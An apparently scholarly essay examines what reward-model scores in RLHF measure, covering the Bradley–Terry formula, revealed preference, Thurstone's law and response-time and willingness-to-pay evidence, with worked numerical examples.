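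In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to the mind, which became known as revealed preference theory. Most economists have not followed him all the way, but some still defend a behavioural interpretation. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote in 2008 that standard economics "does not address mental processes". Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue instead that preferences are real phenomena, on a par with unobservable things in physics such as electrons. Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that most philosophers who work on decision theory agree that preferences are mental states, but questions this consensus. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, defends the consensus against three strategies for reviving Samuelson's approach.

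An important argument for the mental view is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose an annotator picks a legal answer because it cites a relevant case, then learns that the case does not exist and picks the other answer. Her choice changes even though she still wants the same things from a legal answer. People also have preferences they can't express by choosing, such as a preference for winning one lottery prize over another.

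These are good objections to defining preference as choice. They don't refute the choice-tendency reading, because it is a view about what a score measures, not about what preferences are. But the argument from belief shows that a score depends on what judges knew when they chose. If a developer gave the judges a tool for checking citations, the scores could change even though nobody wanted anything different.

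Guala, in *Preferences*, rejects both sides of the dispute. He holds that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different underlying causes in different choosers. Fragility, too, is a disposition with different causes in different things, since a wine glass and a biscuit both break easily but for different physical reasons. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* goes further and denies a sharp line between mental and behavioural accounts. Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays, for example in evaluating options and motivating action. The paper argues that hypotheses about such roles reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, saying that a judge has a preference in the functionalist's sense adds little to saying what the judge would pick in various circumstances.

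The disagreement matters in practice when a language model supplies the labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that, if preferences are mental, machines and institutions may lack them and still behave in ways that we can interpret as choice. On the choice-tendency reading, a score gives the log-odds that the judge picks A, whether the judge is a person or a language model. The strength reading would also require an argument that the language model wants something, or at least that one response seems better to it by some amount.

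## The view that scores are a device for fitting and ranking

On the fitting-device reading, a reward score only has to be useful for a task, such as predicting the next label or ranking the better of two responses higher. It doesn't have to measure anyone's desires, or even match the odds that a judge picks one response over another. For ranking, only the order of the scores matters, as with call numbers on library books. Developers have a practical reason to like this reading, because their data rarely determine the distances between scores. But most ways of training a language model use those distances, which a ranking alone does not supply.

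### What a ranking requires

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list assumptions under which the Bradley–Terry formula would describe annotators. Each response has a fixed true utility, given its prompt. An annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and always picks the higher total. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, as it would if the biases were independent and Gumbel-distributed. A 75% win rate for response A over response B then means that a quarter of annotators have biases that favour B by enough to outweigh A's higher utility. Sun and colleagues note that the formula would also follow if the scores were fixed and each comparison were partly random.

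They then argue that a reward model can be useful without satisfying these assumptions. It needs only what they call order consistency. If $r$ is the true utility and $\hat r$ the learned score, then for every two responses

$$(\hat r_A-\hat r_B)(r_A-r_B)>0$$

The product is positive only when both differences have the same sign, so the learned scores must put responses in the true order. If the true utilities are 0, 1 and 5, learned scores of 1, 2 and 3 meet this requirement, as do −40, 0 and 0.1. Bradley–Terry training is one way to obtain such scores.

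Sun and colleagues offer a simpler method. They separate the responses from their pairs, label the winners good and the losers bad, and train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. A response's score is the classifier's log-odds that the response is good. Suppose that A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 90%, and that judges compare each pair equally often. A then wins 82.5% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 17.5%, so their scores are 1.55, 0 and −1.55. The order is the same as under Bradley–Terry, but the gap between neighboring scores is 1.55 instead of 1.10.

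The classifier can misorder responses if the pairing is uneven. Suppose judges compare A only with B and prefer A 75% of the time. They compare B ten times as often with a poor response, and prefer B 90% of the time. B then wins 84% of its comparisons overall, so the classifier ranks B above A even though A usually beats B. Bradley–Terry avoids this mistake because it accounts for the opponent in each comparison.

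Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used existing reward models in place of human annotators and made between 5% and 38% of the simulated labels wrong. They then used each newly trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the pick with the stand-in annotator. The classifiers did better in most conditions, and their lead held for training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 labels, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. A 2025 review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, endorses the same conclusion about noisy labels.

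The simulated annotators made mistakes according to a logistic curve, so the Bradley–Terry formula was true of the labels, yet a method that ignored it usually produced better picks. A formula can evidently describe the judges correctly without yielding the most useful scores. However, picking the best of 500 responses uses only their order, so the experiment could not have detected any harm from getting the distances between scores wrong.

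Sun and colleagues also prove that a model which reproduces the labels will recover most of the true order, but the guarantee is modest. If the model agrees with 99.5% of the labels, and the annotators are right at least 97% of the time on nearly every pair, one version of the theorem guarantees the correct order for just under 70% of pairs. Real annotators make more mistakes than that, so the case for the classifier depends mainly on the experiments.

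### Fitting without a true score

Order consistency still refers to a true utility. Sun and colleagues even assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference in utility is larger, which is the premise of the strength reading. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) does without a true utility. It starts from the records, each with a prompt, a winner and a loser, and defines for every pair of responses A and B the proportion of records in which A wins. Bradley–Terry training fits scores whose predictions come as close as possible to these proportions, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If some set of scores reproduces the proportions exactly, training with enough data and a flexible enough network will find it. Otherwise training finds the closest approximation.

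Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry formula can fit comparison data exactly even when nobody has judged the responses. Developers sometimes create comparisons by taking the winner from a good language model and the loser from a bad one. Suppose the good model writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, while the bad model writes A 20% of the time and B 80%. A is recorded as beating B with probability 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, and B as beating A with probability 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. The odds are 6 to 1, so the score gap is ln 6, or 1.79. Up to a constant, each response's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the good model's probability of writing it and the bad model's. If the two models write independently of each other, the formula always fits such data exactly. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that a process of this kind could have produced any choice proportions that fit Bradley–Terry.

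When the fit is inexact, the scores depend partly on which pairs the developer happened to collect. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contains a general proof of this. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time, which Bradley–Terry cannot match exactly. If the judges compare A with C ten times as often as either other pair, the best-fitting score gap between A and C is about 1.16, so the model predicts that A beats C 76% of the time. If the same judges instead compare A with C a tenth as often as either other pair, the gap is about 2.05 and the predicted rate is 89%.

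### One label per pair

Most reward-model data are too sparse to show how often judges would choose A over B. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from competing language models. It had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-model data set, each response appears in only one comparison, so 1,000 responses yield 500 labels. To estimate 1,000 separate scores from random pairs, even the best possible method would need a number of comparisons proportional to 1,000 × ln 1,000, which is about 7,000. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, conclude that a single comparison cannot show what fraction of repeated comparisons A would win.

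The training loss makes this worse. For a pair with one label, in favour of A, the loss is 0.313 when A's score is 1 higher than B's, 0.127 when it is 2 higher, and 0.007 when it is 5 higher. Widening the gap always makes the label more probable, so no finite gap fits best. This is true whether the judge found the choice obvious or picked at random. A few more labels may not help. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a response that people prefer 80% of the time but that wins every comparison in a small sample. With three labels, such a response wins all three 51% of the time.

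Actual reward models nevertheless produce finite gaps, partly because the network generalises. Suppose four pairs each contain a short and a long answer to a household question, and judges pick the short answer in three. If the network represents the four pairs as alike, it gives them all the same gap, which settles at 1.1 in favour of the short answer. If it distinguishes them, training can keep widening all four gaps, three in favour of the short answer and one in favour of the long. The same labels can therefore lead to odds of 3 to 1 or to near certainty, depending on which comparisons the network treats as similar.

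The 1.1 is still meaningful, because a developer can check the prediction it implies against new labels. Sun and colleagues prove that, as labels accumulate, the differences between a suitable network's scores converge on the true differences in utility. Their proof assumes that true utilities exist and vary smoothly with the way the network represents text. The result is encouraging for large data sets, but it does not show that any particular finite data set is large enough.

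Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, also affects the gap. If a developer adds a penalty of λ/2 times the square of the gap to the loss for one pair, a single label for A produces a gap of about 1.6 and a predicted win rate of 84% when λ is 0.1. When λ is 0.01, the same label produces a gap of about 3.4 and a win rate of 97%. The judge's label is the same in both cases, so the difference between the predictions comes from the developer's choice of λ. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reports that predicted probabilities commonly drift towards 100% in Bradley–Terry reward models, describes this as a failure, and adds a different penalty to keep the gaps finite.

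The point at which training stops also matters, because some score gaps grow faster than others. A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal representation of a response. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of a training step depends both on how wrong the model is about a pair and on how far apart the two representations are. If we count only the changes to the last layer, doubling that distance makes a step widen the gap four times as much. Stopping early therefore tends to leave a larger gap between responses whose representations are far apart than between near-identical responses, even if the judges were equally sure about both pairs.

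Xie and colleagues found this pattern in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Among pairs about which a model was equally wrong, the training signal was stronger when the representations were farther apart. It was weakest for reasoning problems, where a correct and a wrong answer may differ by a single logical step. It was stronger for safety questions, where one response might refuse and the other comply. When they divided each pair's contribution by the distance between its representations, scores on the reasoning problems improved by more than 5%.

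### When order is enough

Whether uncertain distances matter depends on what a developer does with the scores. Under the test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), the developer can safely leave the distances uncertain if all the sets of scores that fit the data equally well lead to the same result.

Picking the best of several responses passes the test even if the data reveal only the order of the scores. Deciding how many responses to generate requires more than the order, because another attempt takes time and its expected benefit has to be worth the delay. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses the order to construct the distances this decision requires, replacing each raw score with the proportion of the language model's responses that would score lower. On this scale, a rise from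 the 50th to the 60th percentile justifies as much waiting as a rise from the 85th to the 95th, whatever the raw scores were.

Which of two language models has the higher average score can depend on more than the order of the responses. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, 1 and 5. A model that writes the worst and the best equally often has an average score of 2.5, and a model that always writes the middle one has an average of 1. If the scores are 0, 1 and 1.5 instead, the order of the responses is the same, but the first model's average falls to 0.75 and the second is now ahead. Reinforcement learning raises a model's average score, so it has to make comparisons of this kind.

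Training the language model requires only the order of the scores if nothing limits how far the model can move from its starting point. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the highest average score then comes from always writing the top-scoring response. A top score of 1.5 therefore leads to the same result as a top score of 5. But the model then gives everyone the same answer, including people who would have preferred another one, so developers generally add a limit to prevent this.

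Even without a limit, the distances between scores affect how quickly training progresses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every response correctly can still train a language model extremely slowly if the responses the language model is likely to write have almost the same score. The lower bound on training time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of those scores, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as long. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model whose scores were more spread out sometimes trained better than a more accurate one. In some runs, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward that the researchers were trying to increase.

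These results show that the spacing has to be useful, but not that it has to measure anything. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, use a generative reward model, which judges in words, only to decide which of two responses is better. One version of their method gives each response a reward proportional to the number of others in its group that it beats. They say rewards should preserve order and reflect how much better one response is than another, and they argue that counting wins does both. The second claim is doubtful, because four consistently ranked responses have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins whether the best is barely ahead or far ahead. Yet training with these evenly spaced rewards gave a result of 41.3% on AlpacaEval2, a test of chat responses, compared with 35.8% with the generative model's probabilities as rewards.

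### Training with a limit on drift

In standard RLHF, the limit is the penalty for moving away from the starting language model, called the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the objective as the average score minus β times the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{ref})$, where $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability that the reference model gives a response and $\pi$ is the probability after training. The weight of the penalty is β, so a larger β means less change, the reverse of its effect in Halpern and colleagues' version of the formula.

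At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can bring no further gain. This means that $r-\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{ref})$ must be the same for every response, and rearranging gives

$$\pi \propto \pi_{ref}\, e^{r/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model writes three responses equally often and β is 1. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the trained model writes them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. With scores of 0, 1 and 5, it writes them 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6% of the time. The order is the same in both cases, but the second model almost always gives the same response. A developer who knew only the order could not tell which model to aim for.

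At this point it may seem that the scores must measure how much better one response is than another, since the result depends on their size. But if the scores obey the Bradley–Terry formula, $e^{r_A-r_B}$ is simply the odds that a judge picks A over B. We can therefore write the optimum without any scores:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(B)}\left(\frac{P(A\text{ chosen over }B)}{P(B\text{ chosen over }A)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

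Suppose the reference model produces B twice as often as A, and judges pick A over B three times in four. With β at 1, the trained model produces A 1.5 times as often as B. With β at 0.5, the judges' odds of 3 to 1 are squared to 9 to 1, and the trained model produces A 4.5 times as often. The only information about the judges in this calculation is their odds of choosing A, so the result would be the same if they had strong desires, weak ones or none.

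Direct preference optimisation uses this relationship in reverse, fitting the language model's probabilities directly to the labels. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, it worked about as well as reinforcement learning or better. Developers who use it still rely on distances, although it produces no separate table of scores.

The equation also shows why single labels are dangerous. If A wins every recorded comparison with B, the estimated odds are infinite, and the optimal model never writes B. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this happens however large the penalty on drift is, because any positive power of infinity is still infinite. They suggest that ordinary RLHF avoids the problem because its reward models fit the labels imperfectly. An infinite gap between the scores would fit best, but the learned gap is finite, so the penalty can still limit drift. Direct preference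 optimisation has no separate reward model to fit imperfectly, so it lacks this protection. If they are right, RLHF works partly because its scores are not the ones that would fit the data best, which is a problem for anyone who treats those scores as measurements.

### Why trade in log-odds?

Standard RLHF averages log-odds, so a gain of more than one unit on some responses outweighs a loss of one unit on equally likely others. A rise in the win rate from 50% to 73% is one unit, and so is a rise from 99% to 99.6%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues doubt that developers should treat these as equal improvements. In their general method, a developer can convert win probabilities into rewards with any function that never decreases. If that function is log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the method gives RLHF and direct preference optimisation. They prefer to use the win probability itself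 as the reward. The resulting method, identity preference optimisation, has finite rewards even when one response always wins.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose another conversion. They call a response good if it would beat a chosen reference response. They want the trained model's probability of writing a response to be proportional to the original model's probability of writing it, multiplied by the probability that it is good, so they use the logarithm of the win probability as the reward. For harmlessness, they used a stock refusal as the reference. For helpfulness, they used a score higher than those of about 85% of the starting model's own responses.

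The table applies the three conversions to three responses that beat the same rival 50%, 90% and 99% of the time. The reference model writes the responses equally often, and β is 1. Each row shows how often the trained model writes them.

| Reward | Response that wins 50% | Response that wins 90% | Response that wins 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of winning | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Logarithm of win probability | 21% | 38% | 41% |
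| Win probability | 24% | 36% | 40% |

Changing β would make any row more or less lopsided, but it could not make the rows match. The step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90% in log-odds, but less than a quarter as large in win probability. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Training on log-odds makes the second response about ten times as likely relative to the first, while their conversion makes it only 1% more likely. They doubt that a reward model can reliably distinguish two such responses, and conclude that Bradley–Terry rewards "don't automatically correspond to utilities".

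The strength reading would give a reason for using log-odds. If log-odds measured how strongly people want each response, raising their average would mean giving people more of what they want. This also requires that an even chance of gaining four units be worth as much as a certain gain of two, which a scale of strengths does not guarantee. Someone who rejects the strength reading needs another reason for using log-odds.

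One candidate is that log-odds let a language model imitate its judges. When β is 1 and the reference model gives all responses equal probability, the trained model produces A and B in the same proportions in which judges choose them, and Luce's ratio rule extends those proportions to larger sets. In the example with scores of 0, 1 and 2, judges pick the best response over the worst 88% of the time, so the model is 7.4 times as likely to produce the best as the worst. This might suit requests for a poem or a cat's name, but it suits factual questions less well, because if a quarter of the judges choose a wrong answer, the model should not give that answer a quarter of the time. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that a language model should have information about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Developers can make minority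 choices rarer by lowering β, but the model then no longer matches the judges' proportions.

Log-odds do not follow from the aim of winning comparisons either. With scores of 0, 1 and 5 again, a language model that writes the worst response 70% of the time and the best 30% has an average score of 1.5, which is higher than the 1 of a model that always writes the middle response. But judges would prefer its response to the other model's only 48% of the time, because it usually writes a slightly worse response and only occasionally a much better one. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) makes the general point that maximising the Bradley–Terry score and maximising the chance of winning can lead to different behaviour.

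Convenience is still a good reason to use log-odds. They add up along a chain of comparisons, the arbitrary zero cancels, and the optimum has a simple formula. Other conversions lose some of these advantages. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues need a reference response for each prompt because adding a constant to every score changes the outcome under their logarithmic conversion, but not under a simple difference. On this view, a developer can weigh such drawbacks against results. When Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, their conversion produced higher win rates than raw scores for the same amount of drift. That is a reason to prefer it only for a developer who wants to win more comparisons, and a developer can't learn from the scores whether to want that.

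## Whether choice frequency tracks strength of preference

People often choose more reliably the more they care, but they also choose more reliably when two options are easy to compare. A win rate combines the two effects, which weakens the case for averaging log-odds.

### Equal percentages, unequal gaps

In the 1920s, educational researchers built scales for grading handwriting on the principle that if judges notice two differences equally often, the differences are equal. Thurstone (1927) showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* that this holds only if all the specimens are equally ambiguous.

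His example has three specimens, each more ambiguous than the last. If we take A's discriminal dispersion as the unit, the dispersions of A, B and C are 1, 1.5 and 2.25. B lies 1 unit above A, and C lies 1.5 units above B. With uncorrelated impressions, the law of comparative judgment gives both pairs the same ratio of gap to standard deviation:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+1.5^2}}=\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{1.5^2+2.25^2}}\approx 0.555$$

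On the normal curve, 0.555 corresponds to 71%. Judges therefore pick B over A and C over B equally often, 71% of the time, although the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. Bradley–Terry would assign both pairs the same gap, 0.90.

A good fit would not rule out this error. From the two win rates of 71%, Bradley–Terry predicts that C beats A 86% of the time, and Thurstone's equation gives just under 85%. With 300 judges, the sampling error on that percentage is about two points, which is larger than the gap between the predictions, so Bradley–Terry would seem to fit even though its distances were wrong.

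Equal gaps can also produce unequal win rates, as with the short answers about a kettle and the long ones about pensions. In Thurstone's version, B and C are equally good and both are better than A, but C is much harder to judge. B might beat A 90 or 95% of the time, while C beats A only 70 or 80%. Judges would split evenly between B and C, so Bradley–Terry would have to give them equal scores, which could not match their different win rates against A. A developer could notice this failure only if judges had compared all three.

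Thurstone trusted the assumption of equal ambiguity for lifted weights but not for English compositions. He trusted it for weights because the cylinders look alike and careful experimenters even keep them at the same temperature. Chatbot responses are more like compositions than weights.

Ease of comparison can also depend on the pair, even if neither item is ambiguous by itself. He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study a model that allows for this:

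$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B)=F\left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{d(A,B)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is an option's value, $d$ is a distance that grows as the two options differ more in kind, and $F$ is a link function. The same difference in value produces a more reliable choice when the options are similar. Thurstone's law is a special case in which $d$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. Bradley–Terry is the case in which $F$ is logistic and $d$ is the same for every pair.

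A 1969 experiment shows the effect of $d$ in a task where we can measure the true difference with a ruler. Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked the larger one 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Bradley–Terry would turn these rates into gaps of 1.73 and 0.71, although the difference in area was the same in both comparisons.

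He and Natenzon give other examples that involve choosing for oneself. Experimenters at Caltech adjusted two lotteries for each student until the student chose them about equally often. Students chose a third lottery 95% of the time over the one it was plainly better than, but only 78% of the time over the other. Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, preferred male B to male A in 63% of trials and A to C in 84%. Bradley–Terry predicts that they would prefer B to C about 90% of the time, but they did so in only 69% of trials.

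He and Natenzon prove that their model can reproduce any set of pairwise choices that satisfies one condition. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C more often than the lower of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal. Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of the two, and both the frogs and the inmates violated this stricter condition.

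They call the whole ratio in their formula "strength of preference". In that sense, choice frequency tracks strength by definition. But halving $d$ doubles the ratio without making either option any better, so a developer cannot tell from the ratio how much they would gain by replacing one response with the other.

### What people report about their own choices

People choose an option more often as it improves. In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with a two-in-three chance of winning a prize and a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents. They varied the prize and made each offer 14 times. One participant never accepted when the prize was 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. In between, he accepted more often as the prize rose, and was about evenly divided at 10.6 cents.

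In this case the prize gives an independent measure of how good the gamble is. For other choices, researchers usually have to estimate utilities from the choices themselves, which can make their reasoning circular. If they fit a model in which reliability rises with utility and then plot the same choices against the fitted utilities, a smooth rising curve can appear even if people chose at random. Economists have avoided this by estimating each person's utilities from half of their bets on playing cards and testing the relationship on the other half. People still made fewer errors and decided faster when the difference in expected utility was larger.

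These results show that strength affects frequency, but not that two choices with the same frequency have the same strength. To test that, an experimenter needs a second measure of strength, and the simplest is to ask participants. In *Beyond choice* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2014), 138 people each made 100 choices between pairs of lotteries, and one choice per person was played for real money. For every choice, participants also moved a slider to show whether the lottery they preferred was slightly better, better, much better or very much better than the other.

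The table shows answers from one half of the sample, averaged over two presentations of each pair. A few people are missing from some rows.

| Lottery most people preferred | Alternative | Number who preferred it | Number who called it "much" or "very much" better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% chance of £16 | 15% chance of £15 | 67 of 68 | 18 |
| 15% chance of £25 | 15% chance of £15 | 68 of 68 | 36 |
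| 50% chance of £25, otherwise £12 | 60% chance of £25, otherwise nothing | 63 of 68 | 44 |
| 50% chance of £12, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of £25, otherwise nothing | 62 of 69 | 7 |

Almost everybody took the extra pound in the first row, and 39 of the 68 called it only slightly better. In the third row the majority was smaller, but most people felt strongly. Bradley–Terry would assign a reward gap of 4.2 to the first row and 2.5 to the third, which reverses the order of the stated strengths.

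A defender of the strength reading could exclude the first two rows, as with the misspelled answer, because one lottery in each row is better in every respect. But the last two rows involve a trade-off. Their win rates of 93% and 90% give similar gaps, 2.5 and 2.2, yet six times as many people expressed a strong preference in one row as in the other. These win rates measure how many people chose a lottery, not how often one person chose it over repeated trials. The comparison is therefore evidence against inferring strength of preference from a group's labels, but it doesn't show whether an individual's consistency would have tracked strength better.

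Stated strength is also an imperfect measure of strength of preference. In the first row, 12 people said that a 15% chance of £16 was "very much better" than a 15% chance of £15. Butler and colleagues suspect that some participants were reporting how confident they were that they had picked the right lottery. In later experiments, an introductory example explaining the difference helped. But when neither lottery was obviously better, confidence and stated strength often rose and fell together, so asking people how strongly they prefer an option does not completely separate strength of preference from ease of choice.

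Another part of the experiment varied how easy the lotteries were to compare. Each picture showed which numbered discs would win. When the winning numbers lined up, so that one lottery's advantage was easy to see, only 1.4% of answers favoured the worse lottery. When the winning numbers were at opposite ends of the picture, 10% did. Under Bradley–Terry, the first rate would give a gap of 4.2 and the second a gap of 2.2, even though the prizes and probabilities were the same.

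The similarity of the options also affected how often people chose each one. When participants chose between a sure sum and a 90% chance of £10, raising the sure sum from £4 to £8 increased the proportion who preferred it from 16% to 70%. When the alternative was a 25% chance of £40, the same £4 increase raised the proportion from 44% to 72%. The log-odds of preferring the sure sum rose by 2.5 in the first comparison and 1.2 in the second. A sure sum is more like a 90% chance than a 25% chance, so people found it easier in the first comparison to see when the sum had become large enough to prefer.

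Within each of these series, people chose a better offer more often and said they preferred it more strongly. Choice frequency is therefore a reasonable guide to strength of preference among comparisons of the same kind, but a poor one when some comparisons are easier than others, as must often happen in a data set that mixes poems, medical questions and code.

### What response times can identify

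Choice rates alone may not even show which option somebody values more on average. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) give the example of a person who chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The person's taste for risk varies, and they pick the certain payment 60% of the time. When they do, its utility exceeds the lottery's by at most 0.83, but when they pick the lottery, the difference in its favor can be as large as 2.31. Although the person usually turns the lottery down, its utility averaged over all occasions is about 0.05 higher than that of the certain payment.

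An analyst who assumed symmetric noise, as Bradley–Terry does, would conclude that the person preferred the certain payment. The example assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing on every occasion. Someone who thinks that people only rank their options would reject that assumption, and with it the idea of an average lead.

Response times can help because people tend to decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. If the person in the example chose the lottery rarely but very quickly, that would suggest they strongly preferred it on those occasions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this idea to prove a theorem that requires no assumption about the shape of the noise. If, for every possible cut-off time, A wins at least half of the decisions made by then, A's average utility is at least as high as B's. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 decisions, but B wins 15 of the 20 that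 took less than two seconds. A fails the test because B's quick wins may reflect large differences.

We can also use response times to test the link function if we make a stronger assumption, that the noise has the same symmetric shape for every pair. Suppose that A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. To predict how often A beats B, we first find the time within which judges make two thirds of their picks of B over C, say three seconds. We then multiply 0.9 by the share of picks of A over C that took less than three seconds. If the share is 83%, the prediction is that A beats B 75% of the time, which agrees with Bradley–Terry. If the share is 90%, the prediction is 81%, and the logistic curve must be wrong.

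This calculation compares times from different pairs, so a pair that took longer to read would distort the result. The theorem about average utility is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares decisions about the same two options.

Neither result distinguishes strength of preference from ease of judgement. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that people also take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. That task doesn't require wanting anything, so a quick choice may reflect either a strong preference or a difference that is obvious but trivial.

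### Brain activity before the choice

A measurement taken before people compare two items avoids this difficulty. Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*, reanalysed an experiment in which 12 people viewed 20 consumer items one at a time in a brain scanner. The scanner recorded activity in the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, regions where activity rises with how much people value something. The participants then chose between every pair of items twice, making 4,560 choices in all.

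The larger the difference between the activity two items evoked, the more likely people were to choose the item that evoked more, and the less likely they were to change their choice the second time. A control region showed no such relationship. Each item had been shown alone, so the difference in activity could not have reflected how easy the two were to compare. This is some of the best evidence that a graded quantity in the chooser, and not only the difficulty of the question, affects how reliably people choose.

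The relationship was weak, however. Webb and colleagues attributed more than 95% of the variance in their model to measurement error, though they treat that figure as an upper bound. Brain activity predicted about 58 to 60% of choices correctly, while an item's price and Amazon star rating predicted about 65%. Combining all three predicted about 70%, so brain activity added some information that price and rating lacked. By contrast, in a 2017 experiment, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva found no significant link between the estimated difference in utility between two lotteries and how often people switched.

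### What judges would pay

Whitfill and Slocum apply the same worry to reward models. They compare a spelling correction, like the one to "vinegar", to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Judges would pick the better response almost every time in both cases, so Bradley–Terry would treat the two improvements as equally important.

He and Natenzon's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the spelling correction is worth 0.1 and the distance between the responses with and without it is 0.02, because they are otherwise the same. Suppose the medical correction is worth 10 and the distance is 2. The ratio of worth to distance is 5 in both cases, so with a logistic curve both corrections win 99.3% of the time, although one is worth a hundred times as much as the other.

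Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method can always find the model a developer would prefer if the method is given only labels for which response is better on each prompt. Their proof uses two language models that differ on two prompts, with the first model better on one and the second better on the other. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers the first model and the other prefers the second. Because their labels are identical, any method will choose the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the model they like less.

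The problem arises in practice because training trades prompts off against each other. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began.

The theorem doesn't settle whether choice frequency tracks strength of preference, because its labels contain no noise. The better response wins every time, however small the difference, so nobody could infer strength from how often it wins. If judges were inconsistent, and less so when the difference was more important, we could use repeated labels to tell the two developers apart. Any argument against inferring strength from frequency has to come from examples such as the spelling error and from evidence about how people choose.

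Whitfill and Slocum collected such evidence by asking five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it made each judgement take 6 to 10% longer. One annotator gave a high amount for a pair in which one response listed common data structures and the other was a spreadsheet error message. An annotator gave an amount close to zero for two accurate explanations of "nuclear family", one slightly more formal than the other.

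They then trained one model on the payments and another on the choices alone, and used both to predict payments for new pairs. The first model's squared error was 55.92% lower. This shows that the payments were not just noise, because a model could not have learned to predict noise. Whitfill and Slocum also take it as evidence that Bradley–Terry fails to capture strength, but we would expect a model trained on payments to predict payments better even if Bradley–Terry did capture strength. Squared error also penalises a difference in units. If the payments for three pairs were 1, 2 and 3, and the score gaps were 2, 4 and 6, the score gaps would track the payments perfectly and still have a large squared error. A correlation between score gaps and payments would be a better test.

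They also argue that payments have a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic distribution they say Bradley–Terry implies. But the logistic curve in Bradley–Terry describes the noise when judges compare one pair, not how values vary from pair to pair. Similarly, the errors of a bathroom scale can follow a bell curve whatever the weights of the people who stand on it. A data set full of nearly identical responses would produce many small payments whether or not Bradley–Terry was true of each comparison.

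A smaller experiment offers better evidence because it judged success by annotators' overall preferences rather than by payments. Annotators compared two language models that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, they chose the better response and said what the improvement was worth. They then said which model they preferred overall. The method that used payments selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for the method that used only choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the payment method was right 44 times and the choice-only method 16 times, since both could be right when an annotator was indifferent.

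People evidently know more about what matters to them than a single choice reveals. But the choice-based method had only one label per prompt from each annotator, so the experiment showed only that payments are more informative than single labels. It did not show that payments are more informative than the frequencies many labels would provide.

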